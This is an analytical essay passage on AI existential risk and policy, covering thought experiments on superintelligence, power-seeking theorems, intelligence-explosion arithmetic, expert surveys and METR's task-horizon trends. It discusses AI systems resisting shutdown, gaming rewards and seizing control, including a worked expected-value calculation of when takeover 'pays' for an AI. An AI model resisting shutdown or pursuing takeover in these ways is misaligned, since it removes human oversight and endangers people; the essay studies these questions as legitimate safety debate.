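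President Donald Trump's position shifted in the fall of 2026. On September 14 he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he created a task force on the subject (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", while conceding that some aspects of AI needed careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

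Trump thus came to accept that AI needs some management, but not that it needs strict laws. A statute would limit his officials' discretion over new models as well as the companies' freedom.

Someone can reject the idea that AI is a normal technology and still oppose a slowdown. The LessWrong post *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must keep control of its direction and must not slow its defenses while its adversaries improve their attacks. This argument is stronger against a pause in one country than against a treaty that also bound China.

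Narayanan doesn't share the administration's reasoning. On the *Capitalisn't* podcast episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI With Arvind Narayanan*, he called talk of a Manhattan Project for AGI "deeply misguided". He thinks AI's economic value won't come from any single capability, so the country that uses AI well will gain more than the one that invents it first. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* similarly said that a superb model on a lab's own server isn't enough, because armies and companies still have to put it to use. If so, a short delay at the frontier would harm the United States less than the administration fears. The research organization RAND counts managing large-scale AI risk as one of five races between countries, since accidents and misuse reduce what a country gains from AI.

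### When defenses are too slow or a mistake is too large

Supporters of restraint can accept nearly all of the resilience agenda and still doubt that it is enough. One reason is that a developer can release a more capable model every few months, while the people who run hospitals and power grids may need years to replace old systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore protects workers from sudden unemployment but not against misuse.

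Cryptography became an urgent example of adaptation in early December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that US security agencies and eight large companies had called for a rapid move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. In 2022 the government had set itself a target of 2035. Organizations have to replace the encryption in many devices and programs, and the replacement can't protect messages that someone has already copied and stored. Mowshowitz argued that AI will gain dangerous abilities nobody had considered, and that this would be worse if American companies didn't have a large lead.

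So far the damage has been limited. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) said that security testers had carried out most of that fall's important hacks, but that the world was living on borrowed time. A week later, Mowshowitz reported that hackers had taken billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though such a theft doesn't require AI.

The deeper objection to relying on resilience is that it works only if society survives the mistake. A hospital can restore its records from a backup after an attack, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no such recovery from a misaligned superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said it would be "hard for humanity to recover" (Patel, 2026). He thinks superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, and wants companies to pause work on better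 algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, rejects the claims that control is sufficient without alignment and that speculative risks should have low priority. Waiting for better evidence of misalignment may increase the danger, because companies are building the systems that might be misaligned while researchers study the problem. Astronomers, by comparison, had years to measure the path of the asteroid YR4, and their measurements didn't bring it any closer.

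Narayanan and Kapoor answer that restraint would be fragile too. If governments relied on keeping AI in a few hands, a cheaper training method or a theft could spread it anyway, and the damage would be greater if they had neglected other defenses. This is a good reason to build those defenses under any policy, but a weaker reason to reject a delay, since a few extra months could also help hospitals prepare.

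They also deny that a breakthrough in a laboratory would automatically give AI power over the world. For example, a superintelligent system would still need years of trials to show that a new drug worked. But an AI seeking power might choose methods that avoid such delays, such as breaking into computers.

Their resilience plan depends on Congress, federal agencies and thousands of local organizations acting together, and they admit the US government is bad at this. A government that can't organize better security for hospitals might also run a licensing agency badly. STABL plans to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research, hoping for an early warning. In 2025 its founders told policymakers to be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changed, but they didn't say how strong the evidence would have to be or how quickly governments could act on it.

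## What thought experiments about superintelligence can and cannot show

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep AI under control. The fear of superintelligence goes back to thought experiments, in which a writer imagines a situation and reasons about what would follow. The best-known ones date from 1965 to 2012, before anyone had built a large language model.

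### The original arguments

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the war, described an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
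3. The machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. Machines would therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it follows only if the improvements remain large and fast enough for the process to accelerate, which he didn't show. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

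Good's argument is about ability and leaves open what the machine would aim for. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It improves itself, resists attempts to change its goal, and turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. This AI, known as the paperclip maximizer, destroys people without malice, because they take up space and are made of material it can use.

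In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI could be dangerous with almost any goal. His example was a robot built to play chess. Unless its designers took precautions, he argued, it would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, all to play better chess. He called such tendencies drives and thought careful design could counteract them.

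Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, turned these ideas into two general claims. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same things help with most of them. Together with some premises that the stories take for granted, they give this argument:

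1. A highly intelligent AI could have almost any final goal.
2. For most final goals, it would help the AI to survive, keep its goal, and gain abilities and resources.
3. The AI will therefore pursue these things.
4. It will pursue them even at the cost of taking control from people, because nothing in its goals gives it enough reason to stop.
5. It will be capable enough to succeed.
6. People will therefore lose control of their future permanently, and perhaps their lives.

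### Possible, likely and likely soon

An argument from a thought experiment about superintelligence can support the conclusion that catastrophe is possible, likely, or likely soon, and each conclusion needs more justification than the one before.

| Conclusion | What it needs beyond the story |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe is possible | People can build a system with the abilities and the goal described |
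| Catastrophe is likely | Ordinary training tends to produce dangerous goals, developers fail to notice or correct them, and neither people nor other AI systems can stop the result |
| Catastrophe is likely soon | All of this, plus evidence that sufficiently capable systems will exist within a few years |

The orthogonality thesis supports only the weakest conclusion. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog by the philosopher John Danaher, stressed that Bostrom's claim is about what "could be". Carmakers could paint a car almost any color, but we can't infer from this how many pink cars are on the road. The thesis does rule out the idea that any machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be kind.

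The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument that catastrophe is likely into six premises, each with its own probability. The premises are that by 2070 (1) people will be able to build powerful AI agents, (2) they will have strong reasons to do so, (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use, (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over people, (5) those agents will succeed completely, and (6) this will be a catastrophe. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Multiplying in this way can understate the danger, because a catastrophe might happen in some other way.

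AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists many gaps in a similar argument but notes that someone may be able to fill them. These gaps therefore lower confidence in the conclusion without showing that it is false.

These thought experiments don't show when superintelligence will arrive. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His forecast was wrong, but his reasoning about what would follow could still be right. People who expect superintelligence soon need a separate argument, based on trends. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that if exponential progress continued, AI would surpass people at essentially everything within a few years. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called the trend "not certain" but said it had a ten-year record.

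### From useful to dangerous

The most disputed step is the one from "power would help the AI" to "the AI will take it". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

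Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, few would rob for it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. An argument for halting AI needs to show that AI systems would try to rule the world, and he thinks its defenders have mostly argued that the systems would want some resources.

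They can reply that an AI with the wrong goals wouldn't share his scruples. Thorstad agrees that training can go wrong. A simulated agent that earned rewards for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. But these were very simple systems, and some misalignment is harmless, such as an AI caring slightly too much about whether people drank green tea. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about human control, or so much about something else that it would sacrifice that control.

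He also points out that language models understand moral objections. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to test treatments. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is good evidence against the old picture of a machine that follows instructions so literally that it causes disaster. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI agent would do during a long task, since an agent can recognize that an action is wrong and still take it.

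### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to replace thought experiments with mathematics. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the world as a finite set of states, like the positions in a video game. An agent moves between states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. The paper leaves the rewards unspecified and examines what an optimal agent would do under most ways of assigning them.

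A small example contains the main idea. Suppose an agent must end up in one of three states and stay there: switched off, in a red room or in a blue room. It cares only about its average reward in the long run. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can go to these states in six different ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them, so in the other four the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. With *n* possible end states, the share of assignments that favor avoiding shutdown is

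(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*.

For 1,000 end states, this is 99.9%. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays in one final state, but a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore make it best to stay alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average reward an agent could expect across many possible goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, one that can choose the better of two states can expect 2/3, and one that can choose the best of nine can expect 9/10. An agent with more options therefore has more power in this sense, whatever its goal.

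The proofs cover agents that always make the best possible choice in a finite world they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues count every rearrangement of the rewards equally when they say "most." They acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more probable than others, that designers try to choose good rewards, and that trained systems are rarely perfect. They only conjecture that agents that always choose perfectly would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they say nobody yet understands formally when seeking power means disempowering others.

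*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the requirement that the agent act optimally. It extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing the agent's target can redirect its choices from one outcome to another. This is closer to real AI systems, but "most" still refers to a count of possible targets.

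Turner has since criticized his own early work. On his website, TurnTrout, he says he "misdirected thousands of hours" to proving such theorems because he had wrongly thought that trained AI systems maximize reward. In training, rewards change a model's parameters, and the resulting model may not aim for reward. He still prefers the 2022 result, which he thinks might apply to realistic systems. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he worried that activists in Washington were basing some of their policy proposals on unsound arguments.

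### Counting goals

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking over the world. An agent might preserve its options in order to help people or save whales. An AI's resistance to shutdown would make a takeover harder to stop, but it doesn't show that the AI would attempt one.

He also tests the counting method with an imaginary place called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states. An agent that enters can never leave and does nothing but count sheep. If the network has 10,000 end states and the rest of the world has 1,000, about 91% of the ways to assign rewards now favor going to Dreamland. If the theorem is a good guide to behavior, designers can make an AI safe by adding more of these states. If a sophisticated AI would recognize that the states all amount to the same thing, then the number of states isn't a good guide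 to its behavior and can't show that it would resist shutdown.

Thorstad's other objection is that goals aren't drawn at random. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. He is unlikely to become a robber, even though swapping the two numbers would make him one and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. His upbringing made some values far more probable than others, and training does the same for an AI.

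This is a strong objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't show that training produces safe goals. A good upbringing includes years of correction by people more capable than the child, and developers may not have that advantage over a superintelligence. A theorem about all possible rewards can't establish whether training is more like an upbringing or a lottery, because that depends on facts about actual AI systems.

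Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), found that rationality alone makes an agent with randomly selected desires more likely to preserve those desires, leave less to chance, and make choices that give it more choices later. The last two tendencies conflict when the agent considers a bid for power, which may open up many new possibilities but has results that are hard to predict. Gallow says he has "no idea" which would prevail in a given decision, and he concludes that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

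Even the tendency to preserve one's goals is disputed. This matters because an AI that didn't care about keeping its goals would have less reason to resist retraining. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality requires an agent to pursue the goals it has, but not to keep them. An agent that drops a goal no longer has any reason to pursue it, so it makes no mistake. One objection is that an agent that still wants paperclips can foresee that losing this goal would mean fewer paperclips, which gives it a reason to keep the goal.

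### When the prize is total control

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reaches a conclusion more favorable to Bostrom. Tarsney also assigns goals at random, but his agents face a branching series of choices and chance events, and each picks the branch with the best expected result by its own standards. If one position lets an agent do everything another position allows, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than the other. If that position expands the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to reach it.

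A made-up example shows how likely success must be before an AI would gain by trying to take control. Suppose the AI values the best possible future at 1 and the worst at 0. It expects a future worth 0.9 if it takes control, 0 if it tries and fails, and 0.5 if it keeps working for people. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 56% (0.5 ÷ 0.9). If working for people is worth 0.85 to the AI, the chance must be above about 94%. Developers could therefore reduce the danger by making takeover harder, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor want, or by training AI to place a higher value on a future in which people remain in charge.

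But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can then predict the choice for every mix of goals. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. It can either rule one out and leave the other three equally likely, or raise one to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome will choose the first option, while an agent that wants only to reach one outcome will choose the second. Nobody can say which option gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals.

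The difficulty disappears when an agent can gain nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about any outcome is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument is more informative about an AI with a good chance of total control than about one AI among many, in a world where bids for power are risky and usually fail. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he is unsure whether aligning them will be hard. He also ignores the possibility of an AI being averse to seizing power.

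One agent can gain power without taking it from another. If friends will each accept any pizza that another suggests, each of them has complete control over the order. Conflict begins when they want different toppings and refuse to give way. Even then, an agent may stop well short of destroying its rivals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that states seek power without wiping out every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

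Thorstad and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that power is useful, and both think that whether this leads to catastrophe depends on facts about how AI systems acquire their goals. Tarsney's result makes it especially important to know whether one AI could get far enough ahead to control everything, as an intelligence explosion might allow.

### Amodei's charge of a hidden assumption

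In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts that powerful AI could escape human control but rejects the claim that it inevitably would. He thinks pessimists tacitly assume that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it purely by calculating consequences. He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. Models pick up many humanlike motivations and characters, which he calls personas, from the human writing in their training data.

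Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals makes no difference. He and others write about an AI with one goal because it is easier to explain, but an AI with a hundred goals could behave the same way. Suppose an AI wants a garden of 1,000 flowers and as many paperclips as possible. Once it has planted the flowers, it will use everything else to make paperclips. People who share his view say they argued for single-minded behavior rather than assuming it.

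The garden example answers Amodei's point about the number of goals, but the AI in it still tries to get as much value as possible and has no rule against taking what it needs. If it also cared strongly about human freedom, or refused to take certain actions, it might not seize control to make more paperclips. Pessimists assume AI won't have such limits because they expect the quirks of today's models to disappear as AI becomes more capable, much as a chess player's bad habits disappear with expertise. This is a prediction about what training will do, and imagining a paperclip maximizer can't confirm it.

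Amodei thinks a model might become dangerous by imitating the rebellious machines in the science fiction it learned from, taking a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or developing a power-seeking persona. None of these requires the model to have a single goal.

### Would intelligence explode?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), Thorstad argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he considers an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He doubts it partly because good ideas become harder to find. *Summary*, an outline of his paper, gives the example of drug and crop research, where each advance has required more and more spending. He also expects physical limits on chips and energy, as well as bottlenecks, since a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part.

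Some arithmetic shows what the dispute is about. Suppose the first generation of self-improving AI takes 12 months to build a successor that does research twice as fast. If the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much work, the successor finishes it in 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months. The following generations take 6.75 months, then about 5, and so on. The total for infinitely many generations is

12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months.

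If each improvement instead takes three times as much work as the last, the generations take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. Ideas become harder to find in both cases. An explosion depends on the ability to overcome the difficulty growing faster than the difficulty itself. Thorstad thinks people who predict an explosion have to explain why growth would outpace diminishing returns, though he doesn't claim that diminishing returns rule one out.

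No real process could complete infinitely many generations in four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per generation rapidly approaches zero. This seems very unlikely because developers need time to train and test each model. But growth can be dangerous without being infinite. If each generation took a full month and doubled research speed, AI would still do research about 4,000 times as fast after a year.

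Bottlenecks could prevent that. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that every feedback loop eventually meets a limit, as smartphone sales did when most buyers had a phone, and suggests that computing power could be the limit for AI. In the formula for AI research that Tadepalli used, a hundredfold increase in research labor with the same computing power would make progress only 100^0.55, or about 13, times as fast, but that would still fit ten years of progress into less than ten months. Nobody knows whether the formula would hold with so much more labor. Even if a limit eventually stops the process, it could lie well above human ability.

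*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position between the two sides, concluding that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could credibly change AI's capabilities quickly and in ways that matter for safety. This milder scenario may be enough to justify supporting a license or a pause, since a regulator that needs a year to act could be too slow for either scenario.

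The use of AI in AI research has made Good's idea less speculative. Good imagined a machine that first surpassed people at everything and then began to design machines. By Amodei's account, however, AI is already speeding up work on its successors while people still do part of it. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI might be one or two years from building the next generation on its own. So Thorstad can no longer treat the whole feedback loop as hypothetical.

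But faster progress doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. The leading companies have also been adding chips and spending more on research, so someone would have to separate the effect of AI's work from the effect of the extra spending. In the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, AI quickly solved problems on which people had been stuck for decades, which counts against the view that good ideas always become harder to find. Mathematics is still a poor guide to the bottlenecks Thorstad has in mind, because AI research, unlike mathematics, requires experiments on expensive chips.

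### Thought experiments in science and ethics

A thought experiment can refute a general claim without new data. Galileo used one against the old belief that heavier objects fall faster. He imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If the belief were true, the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone, because the light stone would hold it back, but also faster, because the pair is heavier, so the belief contradicts itself.

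Philosophers use imaginary cases to test moral principles. In 1971 Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist who needs to use their kidneys for nine months. Many people think it would be permissible to disconnect themselves, even though the violinist has a right to life, so a right to life doesn't seem to include a right to use someone else's body. The case can test this principle regardless of how often such a situation occurs.

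The paperclip maximizer is a useful counterexample to the beliefs that a harmless goal makes an AI harmless and that intelligence guarantees good values. Theorems about idealized agents can be useful too. Tarsney mentions another result of Good's, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Information is almost never free, but the theorem still helps explain why it is worth having.

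An imagined case can mislead when someone uses it to predict what will happen. In 1798 Thomas Malthus reasoned that an unchecked population would double every 25 years while the food supply grew by only a fixed amount, so hunger would hold the population down. The population has since grown about eightfold, and people on average eat better. Malthus's arithmetic was correct, but he underestimated how much farmers could increase their yields, and he didn't foresee that richer families would have fewer children. The paperclip story could fail in the same way if training reliably gives AI systems strong scruples, or if other AI systems restrain any single one.

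During the Second World War, scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Before testing one, they calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, so the reaction would die out. They could do this because they had a good theory of nuclear reactions. No one has a comparable theory of how training gives an AI its goals, so the pessimists and their critics cannot settle their dispute by calculation.

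The physicist Leo Szilard was in a position closer to Good's. In 1933 he realized that if a neutron could split an atom and release more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow. The idea was sound, but he didn't know of any element that would behave this way. After chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, Szilard and others measured the neutrons within months and found that each split released more than two on average. The corresponding number for an intelligence explosion compares how much each improvement in AI speeds up research with how much harder the next improvement is to make. AI companies have most of the data needed to estimate it.

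## What surveys, forecasts and trend lines add

No published measurement shows whether AI research can sustain an intelligence explosion, and nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe. A government that wants a numerical estimate has to survey people or extrapolate from measured trends. Both methods give more information about how capable AI will become than about whether it will escape human control.

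### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15% of those contacted, or 2,778 people, took part. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad" (the survey's example was human extinction). About 38% put the chance at 10% or more, although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

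The answers depended heavily on the wording. One group's median estimate was a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group's median estimate was a 10% chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The 2022 survey had produced the same inconsistency.

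Respondents' answers about dates were also inconsistent. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same odds to machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 2047 estimate was also 13 years earlier than the one in the 2022 survey.

Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI but have no known skill at forecasting. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer. The survey is still good evidence that concern about extinction was common among AI researchers by 2023, but it doesn't show that they wanted a slowdown. Asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, about 35% of respondents chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster.

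### A tournament and a standing panel

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to improve on surveys by making people defend their forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, who had a record of accurately predicting near-term events. The organizers rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuading one another.

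The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. The specialists also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. A government therefore can't use the results to decide which group to believe about extinction.

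A newer panel asks experts and superforecasters about AI every month. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in the April and May 2026 survey gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, the system had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the useful non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

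These dates are much later than the ones in the debate over pacing. Anyone who expects AGI around 2050 has less reason to support an immediate pause, though these experts gave it a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2039. They also answered before most of the acceleration that persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith reached a number by estimating each of his six premises, given the ones before it. His probabilities were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Multiplying them gives

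0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070.

The two premises at 40% are the third, that alignment will be hard, and the fifth, that agents seeking power will succeed completely. The result would be about 21% for someone who finds both likely and puts each at 80%, but 0.3% for someone who puts each at 10%, as they might if they expect developers to fix most faults and governments to stop the rest. The first result is 64 times the second, and nobody has data that would rule out either pair of figures.

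Carlsmith made his 5% estimate public in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

The calculation is more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling who is right. Two people who arrive at 21% and 0.3% can see that they differ about alignment and human resistance and look for evidence on those points.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should give these probabilities no weight. They see only three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic, and think all three fail for existential risk from AI.

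An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the past accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as one, but neither provides evidence about whether people would lose control of a superintelligence. Large asteroid impacts are also rare, but astronomers can estimate their risk because they have counted thousands of small impacts and have a physical theory that connects small impacts to large ones. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI.

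Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other subjects, such as elections, doesn't show skill at predicting an AI catastrophe. They add that ordinary scoring can hardly detect a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom reports it exactly while the other never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, with a common scoring rule, that the first is better.

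That number holds only if most of the questions are about ordinary events. A test made up only of rare events would expose the habit much sooner. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events whose true chance was one in a million, the forecaster should expect about five to occur, but almost certainly none would. Such a test would still measure skill only at predicting those events, so the lack of a reference class remains the stronger objection.

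Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points to a possible error in the other direction. A trend based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe current technology, not the systems people fear.

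Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied in the comments that uncertainty weakens this claim too, because they can't know it if nobody can estimate the risk. A government that refuses to require licenses because they cost too much has also made a judgment about the risk, even if it never writes down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, which is a defensible political principle but doesn't affect how large the risk is.

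The same reader thought the policies Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, such as better hospital security, ought to help even if the risk is high. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, better hospital security would not help.

Another reader pointed out a problem for both sides, which is that a forecast of catastrophe includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. If a forecaster puts the risk at 2% because she expects Congress to pass a strict licensing law, a senator who cites that figure as a reason to vote against the law is misusing it. Legislators need one estimate with the law and another without it, but the surveys and the tournament's headline figures give only one.

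The reliability objection is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement, and not to write a law that depends on the difference between 3% and 10%. It is a weaker reason to do nothing, because lawmakers regularly make decisions about wars and financial crises without a dependable probability. They can still consider how bad a mistake would be and whether they could reverse it.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

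Trend lines start from measurements. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff collect tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pay skilled people to do them against the clock. They then give the same tasks to an AI agent and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ),

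where *t* is the time a person needs and *k* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The number *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter. If *k* were 1, it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the human times come from people new to the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new contractor two hours, and someone who knew the code might need much less time.

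The horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. METR (2026) estimated in a January 2026 revision that it had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period and about every 131 days since 2023. In May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. By then, 50% horizons were hard to measure because METR had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do, and it called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR added much longer tasks in November.

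The 80% horizon would have to double about 5.75 times to grow from 3.1 hours to a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, it would reach that length around the end of May 2028, and at the slower rate, in June 2029.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that the same proportional increase in time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. For AI, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as difficult as tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.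 An exponential trend in time horizons can therefore hide changes in the pace of underlying progress.

The more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. A computer can check the answers to most of them, which also makes them the easiest kind of task for companies to train models to do. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgment. The models designed new tests for AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

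*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the horizon that forecasters would infer from benchmark scores was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam responds to several objections, including that some of the workplace tasks were impossible.

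A gap of this size matters less than it seems if it stays constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 131 days each, AI's performance on real work would lag behind its benchmark performance by about 22 months. But Naam argues that the gap is growing. If he is right, AI is improving more slowly at real work than on the benchmark, and METR's doubling time is a poor guide to when AI will be able to run a long research project by itself.

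### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR has also tried to measure the feedback loop directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

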